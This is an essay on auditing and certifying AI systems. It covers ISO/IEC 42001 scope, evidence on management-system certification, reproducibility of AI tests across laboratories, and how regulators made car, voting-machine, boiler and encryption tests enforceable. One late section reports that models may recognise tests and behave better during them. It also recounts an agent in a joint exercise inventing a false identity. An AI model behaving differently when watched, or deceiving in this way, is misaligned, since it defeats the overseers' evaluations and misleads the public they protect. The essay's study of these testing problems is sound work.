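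In the second stage, auditors check whether the company follows its own written procedures. They interview staff and follow individual cases through the records. For the emergency software, they might choose the March release and look for its risk assessment, its test results, the name of its approver and the alerts it has produced since. If the company's criteria allow at most 1 missed case in 200, and it measured 1 in 100 but released the software without recording why, the auditors have found a nonconformity. If the criteria allow 1 in 50, the same test result would probably not be a nonconformity.

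After the certifier has verified that the company corrected any major nonconformities, someone at the certifier who did not take part in the audit makes the final decision. ISO/IEC 42006 adds rules for certifiers that audit AI management systems. According to Dhiman, a certificate typically lasts three years, with annual surveillance audits that normally cover only part of the system. A company can easily release several models between audits.

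### What Amazon's certificate covers

The resulting certificate is a short document that names the organisation, standard, certifier and dates of validity, and describes the scope. Readers often skip the scope, though it is probably the most important line.

Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud business, announced its first ISO/IEC 42001 certificate in late 2024, from the accredited certifier Schellman. It covered four services but not Amazon's Alexa assistant. The four were Bedrock, which lets customers use language models from Amazon and other companies; Q Business, an assistant for office work; Textract, which extracts text from scanned documents; and Transcribe, which turns speech into text.

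The certificate is evidence that Amazon's management system for those four services conformed to the standard, but it does not show how often Transcribe makes mistakes. When Amazon offers another company's model through Bedrock, it can demonstrate how it selects and monitors that model, but its certificate does not cover how the other company trained it.

None of this makes the certificate misleading if people understand what it covers. But a law that required "ISO/IEC 42001 certification" without fixing the scope would let a company certify a harmless office tool and leave out its most dangerous model.

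### Whose risks does the standard manage?

The Joint Research Centre (JRC), the European Commission's science service, raises a more basic objection in *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, a brief written shortly after the EU adopted the act in 2024. The JRC argues that existing international standards tend to protect the objectives of organisations that use AI, while the act is meant to protect the health, safety and fundamental rights of individuals. In its view, managing risks to an organisation's objectives is fundamentally different from managing risks to individuals.

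A company can reduce its own risk without reducing the risk to patients. When the emergency software misses a patient with a heart attack, the company risks a lawsuit and the loss of a contract. It could reduce both risks by buying insurance and adding a disclaimer to its terms of sale, but neither would help the patient.

ISO/IEC 23894, a 2023 guide to managing AI risk, adapts ISO 31000, a general risk management standard that defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives. An organisation following it starts from its own objectives, which may well include not hurting anyone but need not put that first. The AI Act instead defines risk by the probability and severity of harm. Another limitation is that ISO/IEC 23894 consists of guidance, and the JRC points out that documents containing only recommendations can't confer a presumption of conformity.

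The JRC also wants standards to cover both the AI system and the organisation, and to be explicit enough that providers and assessors know what compliance involves. It warns against accumulating abstract or open-ended requirements. CEN and CENELEC's work for the EU AI Act includes EN 18286, a standard on quality management.

The objection applies only partly to ISO/IEC 42001, because the standard also requires organisations to have a process for assessing how their AI systems could affect individuals, groups and society. Dhiman notes that a companion standard, ISO/IEC 42005, explains how to do this. An auditor could fault the emergency-software company for considering the risk of lawsuits but not the risk to patients. The wording of the NIST framework goes further by explicitly counting harm to individuals and communities as risk.

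But a company can be required to assess a harm without being required to keep it below some level. According to Dhiman, ISO/IEC 42001 leaves the definition of unacceptable risk to context, contracts or the law. The NIST framework does the same with risk tolerance, so following both documents fully would still not give a company an outside limit on missed cases.

The JRC doesn't expect a standards committee to fix a limit for every AI system either. It accepts that this may be impossible for accuracy, and asks instead for requirements that providers show their chosen metrics and thresholds suit the act's objectives. The emergency-software company could still propose a limit of 1 missed case in 50, but it would have to justify that figure in terms of patients' safety instead of its own appetite for risk. The auditor would need enough medical knowledge to judge the justification.

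### What process audits are good for

Defenders of management-system standards can reply to critics that many failures have little to do with a badly chosen threshold. For example, someone may update a model and forget to retest it, or alerts may go to an employee who has left. A process audit is good at finding unassigned responsibilities, missing records and skipped reviews. NIST notes in its Playbook that reports of safety failures often link them to an organisation's dynamics and culture, which a test of the model alone would not reveal.

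These audits can also begin now, because an auditor doesn't need a mature science of AI measurement to check whether a company keeps a list of the systems it operates. Process requirements are also adaptable, which is useful because the JRC itself criticizes existing international standards for not addressing many modern AI systems, such as generative ones.

The defence is strongest for companies with poor or chaotic practices. A first audit may force them to write down decisions they had made by accident, which makes those decisions easier for a regulator or court to challenge later. The defence is weaker for a well-organised company that knowingly accepts a high risk to other people. Such a company may have excellent records, and its auditors would have little to report.

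It is also unclear whether companies change their practices or only their documents. In 2023, NIST said that evaluating whether the framework makes AI systems more trustworthy would be part of its future work. ISO/IEC 42001 has existed only since December 2023, which leaves little time for before-and-after studies, so the best available evidence comes from older standards of the same type.

### Did certification change outcomes in other fields?

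Simply comparing certified and uncertified firms gives weak evidence of what certification does, because well-run firms may be more likely to seek a certificate. If certified factories pollute 30% less than others, but already polluted 28% less before certification, then certification didn't cause most of the difference. Good studies compare changes over time, or match each certified firm with a similar uncertified one.

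Levine and Toffel (2010), in *Quality Management and Job Quality*, used matching to study ISO 9001 in a sample of nearly 1,000 companies in California. Adopters were much less likely to go out of business than the matched companies, and among survivors, adopters' sales, employment and average pay grew faster. Injury rates fell slightly at the adopters, but the total cost of injuries did not. ISO 9001 is a quality standard that wasn't designed to protect workers, so the study doesn't directly test a safety standard. Still, the pattern fits the JRC's worry rather well, since the large gains were in the firms' own success and the effect on people's safety was small. Matching also can't rule out that ambitious managers both sought certification and expanded their firms.

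ISO 14001, the standard for environmental management, is a closer parallel to AI because pollution mainly harms people outside the firm. *Covenants with Weak Swords* (Potoski and Prakash, 2005) examined about 3,000 American facilities regulated as major sources of air pollution. Certified facilities reduced their emissions more than uncertified ones, even after adjustment for past emissions, past compliance and the factors that led facilities to seek certification. This supports the defenders, although statistical adjustment is less convincing than a randomised trial.

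Results elsewhere were less encouraging. Barla (2007), in *ISO 14001 Certification and Environmental Performance in Quebec's Pulp and Paper Industry*, followed 37 plants month by month from 1997 to 2003. Certification did not reduce their discharges of suspended solids or the amount of their process wastewater. With so few plants, the study could have missed a modest effect, but it measured discharges instead of relying on managers' opinions.

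Such mixed results may arise partly because certified companies differ greatly in how seriously they take the standard. Aravind and Christmann (2011), in *Decoupling of Standard Implementation from Certification*, found that American facilities that had implemented ISO 14001 thoroughly performed better environmentally than those that had done so superficially. Both groups held the same certificate, so a regulator who looked only at certificates couldn't have told them apart.

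ISO/IEC 27001 ought to be the most instructive case because, like ISO/IEC 42001, it concerns software and uses a statement of applicability. But the evidence is thinner, and much of it concerns profits or share prices. Security breaches would be a better outcome to study, but, as with AI incidents, companies don't notice all of them, and a certified company with better monitoring might report more simply because it detects more.

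The American factories in the ISO 14001 study also operated under the Clean Air Act, with legal limits on their emissions and inspectors who could fine them, and researchers could compare their emissions in common units. Most AI developers lack these conditions. The study therefore shows that certification can help when added to binding limits and measurement, but it offers much less support for using certification in their place.

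## Can two testers get the same result from the same AI system?

Regulators can fine a factory for its emissions partly because two competent laboratories measuring the same chimney will get similar numbers. If laboratories often disagreed, a factory that failed could hire another and pass. An AI developer that fails a compulsory test will have the same incentive to try another tester, so a regulator needs to know how much results can differ when nobody has cheated.

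### Repeatability and reproducibility

Repeatability is how closely results agree when the same tester repeats the same test under the same conditions. Reproducibility is how closely results agree when different testers apply the same method to the same thing. ISO 5725, the international standard on the accuracy of measurement methods, relates the two through a simple model, which *Statistical evaluation of measurement precision in linear dose-response relationships via interlaboratory studies* (2026) sets out:

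result = overall mean + laboratory's deviation + random error in that run

The laboratory's deviation is the amount by which its results tend to run high or low. If the deviations are independent of the random errors, their variances add up:

reproducibility variance = between-laboratory variance + repeatability variance

Suppose a law requires a chatbot to score at least 90 out of 100 on a safety test. When one laboratory repeats the test, its scores have a standard deviation of 1 point. Slight differences in how laboratories set up the test add a between-laboratory standard deviation of 2 points. The reproducibility standard deviation combines both sources of variation and equals √(2² + 1²), or about 2.24 points.

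The standard deviation of the difference between two laboratories' scores is √2 times that of either score. About 95% of differences fall within 1.96 standard deviations, and ISO 5725 rounds the product of 1.96 and √2 to 2.8. With a standard deviation of 2.24 points for each score, two laboratories may therefore differ by up to about 2.8 × 2.24 = 6.3 points. One could report 93 and the other 87 for the same chatbot, even if both did the work properly.

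A regulator couldn't tell from either score whether the chatbot meets the threshold of 90. About 95% of single results fall within 4.4 points of the overall mean, so a chatbot's overall mean could be below 90 if it scores 92, or above 90 if it scores 88. Repeating the test within each laboratory would not help much. If each laboratory ran it 100 times and reported the average, the random error would almost vanish, but two laboratories could still differ by about 5.6 points. Averaging single results from four laboratories would cut the standard deviation to about 1.1 points, but it would require four tests.

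No laboratory can work out the reproducibility variance alone. Several have to test the same system several times each. *Metric Hub* (2026), a library of data-quality measures for medical AI, gives the usual estimate for laboratories that each run a test *n* times:

reproducibility variance = variance of the laboratories' averages + (1 − 1/*n*) × repeatability variance

Averaging removes most of the random error from each laboratory's figure, so the last term of the formula adds it back to describe a single run.

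AI researchers use "repeatability" and "reproducibility" more loosely than ISO 5725 does. *Semantic repeatability and reproducibility of GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash* (2026) compared the meaning of the models' answers to questions about bird flu, and used "reproducibility" for agreement across reworded prompts. GPT-5 scored 0.962 for reproducibility and 0.932 for repeatability. Under ISO 5725, reproducibility can't be better than repeatability, because the reproducibility variance includes the repeatability variance. A law that demands "reproducible" tests should therefore define the word.

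### What an accredited laboratory has to show

Accreditation bodies judge testing laboratories against ISO/IEC 17025, whose current edition dates from 2017. A laboratory that develops or modifies a method must validate it by showing that it is fit for its intended use. Before using a published standard method, a laboratory must verify that it can perform the method properly.

The laboratory must also identify the sources of uncertainty in its results and evaluate the total. Where a rigorous calculation is impossible, it can estimate the total from theory or experience. It must also compare its performance with that of other laboratories where suitable comparisons exist. It often does this through proficiency tests, in which an organiser sends the same item to many laboratories and looks for outliers.

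A laboratory that declares a pass or fail needs a decision rule, which states how uncertainty affects the verdict. For the chatbot, a cautious rule might require a measured score of 93.7 instead of 90, so that a system whose true score is exactly 90 would have only a 5% chance of passing.

These requirements could apply to AI tests, but AI laboratories lack some of the usual equipment. A laboratory that tests steel can check its machine against a reference block of certified hardness, but an AI laboratory can't buy a language model with a known safety score to check its tests against. Laboratories can at least compare results on a model with publicly downloadable weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour.

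### Three laboratories and one model

*Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*, from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, describes a comparison that three government institutes made in October and November 2024. The American, British and Singaporean institutes each tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, an open model, on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and SQuAD2.0, a reading test in which some questions have no answer in the text. The mathematics scores are percentages of correct answers, and the reading scores combine two kinds of accuracy into one figure out of 100.

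| Test | Singapore | UK | US |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, before Singapore's correction | 89.9 | 94.8 ± 0.6 | 96.4 ± 0.5 |
| Mathematics, after Singapore's correction | 96.2 | 94.8 ± 0.6 | 96.4 ± 0.5 |
| Reading | 77.5 | 73.3 ± 0.4 | 82.7 ± 0.3 |

In the mathematics test, all three institutes showed the model eight worked examples and had it reason step by step. Singapore and the US used the same eight examples, yet their scores initially differed by 6.5 points. The teams shared their code, read the model's answers together, and found that their software extracted the final answer in different ways and allowed different amounts of text for the reasoning. Singapore's score for the same model then rose by more than 6 points.

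The institutes varied the reading test on purpose. The US team spent extra time improving its prompt, gave detailed instructions and had the model reason step by step, while the other two teams gave basic instructions. If a law had set a passing score of 80, the model would have passed the US team's test and failed the other two.

The standard deviation of the three reading scores is about 4.7 points, more than ten times the margins the British and American teams stated. Those margins therefore left out the largest source of disagreement. Three laboratories are too few for a good estimate of between-laboratory variance, and they would have agreed more closely if they had used the same prompt. But a standard that only told testers to "run SQuAD2.0" would still leave choices such as the prompt to them.

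The mathematics result is more encouraging because the gap nearly closed once the teams found its cause. They could find it because they cooperated and showed each other everything. In a dispute over a failed audit, the company and the testing laboratory may both be less open.

### Random outputs

A language model writes by repeatedly choosing the next piece of text, called a token, from candidates with different probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how often it picks a less likely candidate. At temperature zero, it should always pick the most likely one, so the output should be the same every time for the same prompt. In practice the output still varies, according to *Best Practice* (2026), guidance that the same network of institutes published under its new name, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. One reason is that providers process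 many users' requests in batches.

Scores can vary little between runs when a test has many short questions. *Jais 3* (2026), a paper on a family of Arabic-centred models, describes three runs of each model on each test, with only the random seed changed. Almost 90% of the results varied by less than 1 point. The large tests had standard deviations of 0.2 points or less, and the most variable tests tended to be small, with 100 or 180 questions.

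Tests of agents (AI systems that carry out a task through a series of actions) can be much less stable, because an early mistake can affect everything that follows. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) reports 23 runs of the same 95-task test with an unchanged configuration. Scores ranged from 57.9% to 76.8%, with a standard deviation of 5.4 points. By the ISO 5725 rule, two runs in the same laboratory could then differ by about 15 points. Part of this variation came from the automated grader, which wrote new marking criteria for each run.

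Fixing the random seed doesn't remove every difference either. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025), the same models got different scores on mathematics tests when they ran on different computing clusters, even with the same seeds and settings. On small tests, the average of five runs was still volatile. If an auditor runs a small test only once, the score therefore reflects a good deal of chance variation between runs, in addition to the sampling error that affected the hiring software.

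### Prompts, tools and faulty tests

The network's third joint exercise examined how the set-up of a test affects agents. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how teams from the UK, the EU AI Office and Australia gave two open models 40 hacking puzzles from Cybench and 79 from InterCode. Each model attempted every puzzle ten times. The teams then changed one setting at a time, including the prompt and the agent's tools.

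Most of these changes had no clear effect on the overall success rate, which surprised the researchers. When the teams removed a tool, the agents usually found a workaround, such as running system commands from inside a Python program. These workarounds took far more computation. Without the Python tool on InterCode, one model used 13 times as many additional tokens as before, and the other 120 times as many. An auditor with a tight budget might have stopped the agents before they finished and recorded a lower score.

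The choice of puzzles mattered most. With the standard prompt, one model succeeded in about 68% of its attempts on InterCode and 11% on Cybench. If the law let auditors choose the test, two of them could measure "hacking ability" in good faith and reach opposite conclusions.

In the detailed analysis, raising the temperature hurt Model E and barely affected Model F, probably because the testers had turned on other limits on randomness only for Model F. The summary of findings reverses the two models. The slip is small, but it shows why a regulator should ask for the underlying logs as well as the report.

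Some failures had little to do with the models. The instructions for one puzzle referred to a file called "encrypt.txt" that was actually named "encrypt.py", which directly caused four of ten attempts to fail. A keyword search found signs of faults in the test environment in 40% of one model's failed attempts and 13% of the other's. A more capable model might have worked around these faults, so some of the lost points reflected ability. Still, a company would reasonably object to failing an audit because the instructions gave the wrong file name.

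### How hard the testers try

Testers can often get better performance out of a model by improving the prompt, giving it more time to reason or letting it try again, which evaluators call elicitation. Elicitation accounts for much of the gap in the 2024 reading test, and it matters especially when a regulator wants to know whether a model *can* do something dangerous. A tester who gives up early may report that a model is harmless even though a more patient criminal could use it to do harm.

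How testers count attempts can change a score drastically. In the hacking exercise, one model had mixed results on 57% of the InterCode puzzles, solving them on some attempts but not others, and the other model had mixed results on 49%. If a model has a 30% chance of solving a puzzle on each independent attempt, one auditor might report the average success rate of 30%. Another might count the puzzle as solved if any of ten attempts succeeds, which has a 97% chance of happening. The average is more useful to a customer who needs the answer the first time, while the chance of at least one success is more relevant to an attacker who can keep trying.

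Allowing more tokens doesn't always raise the score. When the teams raised the limit from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens per attempt, the agents solved almost no additional puzzles. Seah and colleagues caution that more capable models might make better use of the extra tokens, so a limit that was high enough for these models could be too low for newer ones.

An audit standard has to balance comparable results against prompts that suit each model. Requiring every laboratory to use the same prompt makes their results agree more closely, but the prompt may suit one model and not another. If each laboratory can optimise its own prompt, the score depends partly on the tester's skill, and a company that benefits from a low score has a reason to hire a less skilled auditor. The network's *Best Practice* recommends that scoring always be comparable, but that the treatment of prompts and settings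 depend on the purpose of the test. It also warns testers not to tune their prompts on the questions used for the final score, and suggests reserving 20–30% of the questions for that score as a starting point.

### Automated graders

People can't read every answer in a large test, so evaluators often use another language model to grade them. The grader's scores also vary randomly. In *Beyond Leaderboards* (2026), an automated judge gave average relevance scores of 0.49 and 0.41 to answers based on identical source material. In a separate experiment, the researchers estimated an effect of +23.3 percentage points, then −9.3 points when they repeated it under nominally identical conditions.

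The network's second exercise compared an automated grader with human annotators. *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of two open models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages. The prompts covered privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property, and attempts to trick the model into ignoring its safeguards. The grader disagreed with the annotators on more than 5% of responses in six of the ten languages, including 18.9% in Japanese and 15.0% in Telugu. In the most common type of disagreement, the model gave a warning and then provided harmful content, and the grader accepted the response because of the warning.

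Agents were harder to grade. *International joint testing exercise*, a summary by the UK's AI Security Institute, reports that in the part of the third exercise on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, the two automated graders disagreed with people in about 23% and 28% of cases on average. The automated graders were more lenient than people in most languages. Two laboratories that use the same lenient grader may therefore get similar results that are both wrong.

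The human annotators did not always agree either, for instance over whether an agent may send someone's personal data to a doctor without anonymising it. Better graders won't settle such cases until somebody sets the criterion for what the agent should have done. Singapore AISI and Korea AISI (2026) followed up with another joint test of how agents handle sensitive data.

The second and third exercises provide good evidence about graders but much less about differences between laboratories. Singapore ran most of the multilingual tests itself, and the main results in both exercises come from a single run for each model and language. In the second exercise, however, Singapore repeated the English tests three times and the Japanese tests twice, and judged the results consistent enough to rely on one run.

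### Leaked questions and changing models

Many popular tests are public, so a model may have been trained on the questions and answers. Its score then overstates how well it would do on new questions. Comparing laboratories' results doesn't expose this problem, because they all use the same questions and get the same inflated score. A model with internet access might also look up the answers online during the test.

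Testers can keep the test questions secret. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* describes a NIST programme that tests models on data they have not seen, starting with models that handle both images and text. But an outside laboratory can't repeat a test it isn't allowed to see. A regulator might share the questions with a few trusted laboratories, though each additional one makes a leak more likely.

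The model can change between tests. Most people use leading models through a provider's servers, and the provider can alter the configuration without telling anyone, for example by storing the model's weights less precisely to save memory. The network's *Best Practice* warns that different providers may serve the same underlying model with materially different capabilities. A laboratory that repeats a test a month later may therefore be testing a different system under the same name.

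The guidance advises testers to record the model version, the provider, the exact test code and all the settings, and to keep the full logs. These records help explain a disagreement, but they don't allow anyone to rerun a test on a model the provider has withdrawn. The developer would have to preserve the version the auditor tested.

### NIST's guidance on tests and statistics

NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced draft voluntary guidance on these problems, AI 800-2, in January 2026. The draft covers choosing a test, running it, and analysing and reporting the results. NIST describes its practices as preliminary. According to the announcement, consistent practices for valid and reproducible AI evaluations "are only beginning to emerge".

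The network's July 2026 guidance builds on this draft and adds more advice for outside testers. It concentrates on automated tests of what models can do, mostly with set questions. It does not cover deliberate attempts to defeat a model's safeguards or how to interpret results, and it refers readers elsewhere for the special problems of testing agents. A regulator concerned about dangerous AI would probably want guidance on all three.

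A companion document, AI 800-3, deals with statistics. NIST's *New Report*, which introduced it in February 2026, distinguishes a model's accuracy on the particular questions in a test (benchmark accuracy) from its accuracy on the wider population of similar questions (generalized accuracy). If a tester asks *n* questions *k* times each, the variance of the average score as an estimate of generalized accuracy is roughly:

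variance between questions / *n* + variance within questions / (*n* × *k*)

Scores vary between questions because some are harder than others, and within a question because a model may answer it correctly one time and wrongly the next. Benchmark accuracy covers only the questions in the benchmark, so the variance between questions adds no uncertainty to it.

Suppose a model always answers the same 83 of 100 questions correctly and always fails the other 17. Every run gives a score of 83, so the result is perfectly repeatable. But a new set of 100 similar questions could easily produce a score anywhere from 76 to 90, and rerunning the old questions would not reduce that uncertainty. If the model instead had an 83% chance of answering each question correctly, repeat runs would reduce the uncertainty a lot.

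NIST found milder versions of both patterns. A set of models averaged roughly 83% on two groups of questions, one about data tables and the other about whether arguments are logically valid. The models' results varied less between attempts at the same table question than between attempts at the same logic question, but they varied more from one table question to another. An auditor who saw only the averages would miss this difference.

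Laws will usually be concerned with generalized accuracy, because the public will ask questions that aren't in the test. NIST notes that two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. It recommends considering generalized linear mixed models, which estimate the models' abilities and the questions' difficulty together. In an analysis of 22 leading models, this method often gave more precise estimates, though it relies on more assumptions.

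However, NIST's breakdown of the variance leaves out differences between laboratories, which were the main source of disagreement in the 2024 reading test. A mixed model can include them, but only if several laboratories have tested the same system. Until then, the stated confidence interval will describe how much the score might change if the same laboratory repeated the test, and a regulator may mistake it for the total uncertainty.

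*Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* (Bisconti and Galisai, 2026) proposes that a test should count as reproducible if the measured properties remain stable when testers vary the conditions in a controlled way. This definition suits AI better than requiring identical outputs. A laboratory would first fix the software versions and random seeds to get a baseline, then vary the conditions to reflect normal use and report how much the result changed across runs and hardware. Developers would supply a ready-made test environment so that others could easily rerun the test. This seems workable, but a standard would still have to specify how much change is acceptable, which depends on how close the system is to the threshold.

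### When every laboratory agrees on the wrong answer

Recent models show signs of recognising when someone is testing them. If a model behaves better during tests than in ordinary use, laboratories can reproduce each other's results and still be wrong about how it behaves in ordinary use.

Suppose a chatbot refuses 99 of 100 dangerous requests when the wording resembles a test, but only 80 of 100 when they come from ordinary users. Ten laboratories run the same recognisable test, and all report 99. The between-laboratory and repeatability variances are both zero. In the ISO 5725 model, the error is in the overall mean, which all the laboratories share, so comparing their results can't reveal it. A steel laboratory would check for such an error with a reference block, but AI testers have no equivalent.

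Car regulators had a similar problem with Volkswagen, which programmed its diesel cars to detect official emissions tests and pollute less during them. The cars passed in the laboratory but emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides on the road. Training could produce such behaviour in an AI model without anyone programming it.

More realistic tests should help. In the third joint exercise, one agent invented a false identity and used it to apply for a US social security number, while describing the task as a simulation. Such remarks arose partly because some of the simulated tools didn't work like the real services they imitated. Testers can also search a model's written reasoning for signs that it suspects a test, and the network's *Best Practice* advises them to report any they find. But a model can recognise a test without mentioning it, so an auditor who finds no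 such signs can't rule out that the model behaved differently because of the test.

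## What turns a voluntary measurement into a test the law can enforce?

A test has no legal force on its own, even if every laboratory can reproduce it and no model can recognise it. Suppose the company that makes the emergency-department software publishes a paper on its accuracy. The company ran the software on the records of 8,000 patients who needed a doctor immediately, and the software missed 40 of them, or 0.5%. The paper describes the data, gives the margin of error, notes that few of the patients were children, and comes with the code. Other researchers repeat the analysis and get the same figure. This is good science, but a regulator could not use it to approve the software or take it off the market.

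### Six things a benchmark report can lack

The regulator would need a fixed method. Researchers should change how they define an urgent case when they find a better definition. But if a company can change the definition before each compulsory test, it can choose the one that suits its product.

The regulator would also need a threshold set by someone with the authority to do so. Without one, a miss rate of 0.5% is neither a pass nor a fail. The researchers may call that rate clinically acceptable, but they have no authority to decide that for patients.

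Readers of a scientific paper take much of the data on trust, and the company may have good reasons to keep patients' records private. A regulator who suspects that the company left out difficult cases needs a legal right to access the system and its records, even if the company objects.

The paper describes the version the company tested in March. If hospitals installed an update in July, the regulator needs proof that the tested version is the one in use.

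Scientists who disagree with a paper can publish a reply, but a company that loses its market because of a test needs a way to appeal. Testers make mistakes, such as the wrong file name in the joint hacking exercise.

Finally, failing the test must have a consequence. If the software had missed 5% of urgent cases, the company could have left the paper unpublished and kept selling the software.

The paper's purpose was to measure how accurate the software was, so none of these omissions is a flaw. In other fields, American regulators have supplied most of the six, often starting from a voluntary standard.

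| Field | Who wrote the standard | Who tests | Cost of failing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crash protection in cars (1972) | The federal road-safety agency, with a dummy specified by a society of engineers | The manufacturer, with checks by the agency | Up to $1,000 per car, capped at $400,000, and a possible court order against sales |
| Voting machines | A federal commission, with advice from NIST and election officials | Accredited laboratories | No sales in states that require certification |
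| Boilers | A society of mechanical engineers | The manufacturer, while an independent inspector watches | No lawful installation in most states |
| Encryption modules | NIST, drawing on an ISO/IEC standard | Accredited laboratories | No use by federal agencies to protect sensitive data |

### The crash-test dummy that was too vague

In 1966, Congress required federal car-safety standards to be practicable, to meet the need for safety, and to be "stated in objective terms". One of them, Standard 208, would eventually require new cars to protect people who had not fastened a seat belt, which in practice meant installing airbags. In the main test, a car hit a fixed barrier at 30 miles per hour with instrumented dummies inside. Each dummy's chest could not decelerate at more than 60 g, except for very brief peaks, and the load on its upper leg could not exceed 1,400 pounds.

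These thresholds were precise, but they relied on an imprecise dummy design that the agency had taken from J963, a voluntary "recommended practice" of the Society of Automotive Engineers (SAE). Chrysler, Ford and other manufacturers sued, and the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled in *Chrysler Corporation v. Department of Transportation* (1972).

The majority held that a test is objective if it meets three conditions. It must be "capable of producing identical results when test conditions are exactly duplicated". A rational test procedure must be able to demonstrate the result decisively. And compliance must depend on instrument readings, not on "the subjective opinions of human beings". The judges took this definition from comments by the Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group that wanted the airbag rule to survive. They added in a footnote that a simple visual check also counts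 if it leaves no room for disagreement.

The J963 dummy failed for at least three reasons. Its neck could be very stiff or very flexible, which changed the forces on the head. Its chest could vary enough to produce widely different decelerations. Its head had to be shaped like a human head and have a pliable covering, but J963 didn't specify the covering's thickness. Two manufacturers could therefore follow the document and get different results from the same car.

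J963 was not written for this purpose. An SAE subcommittee noted in May 1971 that it described a research tool in general terms and could serve only as a guide. The agency had cited it as the best specification available.

The agency also promised not to penalise a manufacturer whose own tests were sound if differences between dummies explained the conflicting results. The Sixth Circuit called this promise "illusory", because agency staff would still have to make as many as three subjective judgements, including whether the dummies really were to blame. The court accepted that the agency could force manufacturers to develop new safety technology, but ruled that the agency could not also make them develop the device for measuring whether they had succeeded. The judges struck down only the paragraph that required the J963 dummy and postponed the airbag requirement until a reasonable time after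 the agency issued a better specification.

Judge William Miller dissented on this point. He read "objective" to mean "measurable", and the injury limits already met that standard. Under his reading, manufacturers could have developed airbags while the agency improved the dummy, as long as the agency published the full specification a reasonable time before the rule took effect. He warned that the majority was indefinitely postponing a promising safety device.

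Airbags became compulsory in all new American cars only in the late 1990s. The court was only partly responsible for the delay. In *Pacific Legal Foundation v. Department of Transportation*, a later appeals court recalled that the 1972 rule had also failed in Congress. *The Process of Evaluation and Documentation of Crash Test Dummies* explains that the agency quickly fixed the problem with the dummy by issuing a much more detailed specification in 1973.

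The agency now takes apart several copies of each new dummy and compares every part with drawings that anyone can obtain and use. Laboratories typically check a dummy just before and just after a crash test. The agency allows some variation in results. For one design of artificial lower leg, it tested samples from several manufacturers three times each and accepted responses within 10% of the average.

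The Sixth Circuit was interpreting one statute, so its definition does not bind anyone who writes an AI law. But an AI company could make the same complaint as Chrysler if it passed its own test and then failed the government's. The definition would rule out many current AI tests because they rely on human graders. Even the sample requirement for hiring software depends on recruiters' opinions. A regulator could copy the agency's remedy by publishing the test code, the prompts and the grader, and by stating how much variation it will accept.

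### Voting machines

Under the U.S. Code's *Certification and testing of voting systems*, states can choose whether to use the federal testing programme. The programme tests systems against the Voluntary Voting System Guidelines, which the Election Assistance Commission, a federal agency, adopts after advice from a committee that NIST chairs. According to the Commission's *Overview of Voting Systems Testing and Certification in the United States* (2025), 41 states require some part of the programme. Ohio requires a federal certification number for equipment first certified or acquired since December 2008. Kentucky requires a report showing that a system meets the federal standards, and Arizona requires approval by a federally accredited laboratory.

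The guidelines start with 15 broad principles, such as access for all voters regardless of their abilities, and break them down into more than 1,000 requirements. Where a requirement is open to interpretation, the commission can add "test assertions", detailed conditions that make laboratories test in the same way. The subcategories of NIST's AI framework are closer in generality to the principles than to the requirements, and they have no equivalent of the test assertions.

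Congress made one technical limit compulsory in every state. Voting machines used in federal elections may not exceed the error rate in earlier standards from 2002. Those standards aimed for at most one error in 10 million ballot positions, a figure that engineers proposed.

The programme also handles changing versions well. Before the commission certifies a system, the laboratory must deposit the source code, a description of how the manufacturer built the software from it, and file signatures that reveal any alteration. The U.S. Election Assistance Commission's *Voting System Testing and Certification Program Manual* also provides for tools that identify the software on a machine, so officials can compare it with the certified version. Manufacturers can make small changes, such as security patches, through a shorter procedure.

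Under a draft of the U.S. Election Assistance Commission's *Testing and Certification Program Manual Version 3.1* (2024), a manufacturer that fails can correct the defects, ask the commission to reconsider, or appeal. The commission can also withdraw a certificate later.

There is no federal fine for selling an uncertified voting machine, but going without a certificate can keep a vendor out of most states. Stella (2026) reports in *Despite Trump’s efforts to kneecap it, a key federal election agency* that VotingWorks' open-source system won certification in September 2026 after nearly two years. Its director said VotingWorks could previously offer the system in only a very small number of states and can now offer it in almost all of them.

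The arrangement works only if the commission can act. Any change to the guidelines needs three commissioners' votes, and there have been no commissioners since July 2026, when the White House effectively removed the last three. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Commission Without Commissioners* (2026), earlier gaps delayed updates to the guidelines and the accreditation of laboratories. Staff can still certify machines, but only against rules from 2021 or earlier. That is tolerable for equipment that counts paper ballots, but an AI standard that hadn't been updated for five years would probably be useless.

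### Boilers and encryption

In 1905, a boiler explosion at a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, killed 58 people. Massachusetts adopted boiler rules two years later, and other states began to write different ones. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) published a uniform code in 1915. It had no legal force until states and cities adopted it, as nearly all states now have.

Under the ASME code, the manufacturer of a power boiler fills it with water and raises the pressure to one and a half times the working maximum. An independent inspector, who often works for an insurance company, watches the test and signs the record. Insurers have reason to be strict because they may have to pay for an explosion. The manufacturer then stamps the metal to identify the boiler as the one that passed. In most states, it is unlawful to install a boiler without the stamp, and state inspectors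 can shut down one that has become dangerous.

FIPS 140 is a federal standard for cryptographic modules, the hardware or software that encrypts data. NIST issues it, but the current version, FIPS 140-3, takes most of its content from ISO/IEC 19790, a voluntary international standard. Accredited laboratories test each module, and NIST and its Canadian counterpart review the test reports and issue certificates. Federal agencies that use encryption to protect sensitive data must use a certified module, and NIST treats data encrypted by an uncertified module as unencrypted. Private companies have to follow the standard only if they want to sell to the government.

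Some of the testing is easy to reproduce because an encryption algorithm should produce one correct output for a given input and key. Keeping certificates current is harder. Each certificate covers one version, so a vendor that repairs a security flaw may have to offer uncertified software until someone has reviewed the repair. Developers that update their AI models every few weeks would face this problem constantly, and a regulator would need something like the voting programme's shorter procedure for small changes. But even a small change to a model's training can alter its behaviour in ways that are hard to predict, so it is difficult to decide which changes should qualify.

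### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

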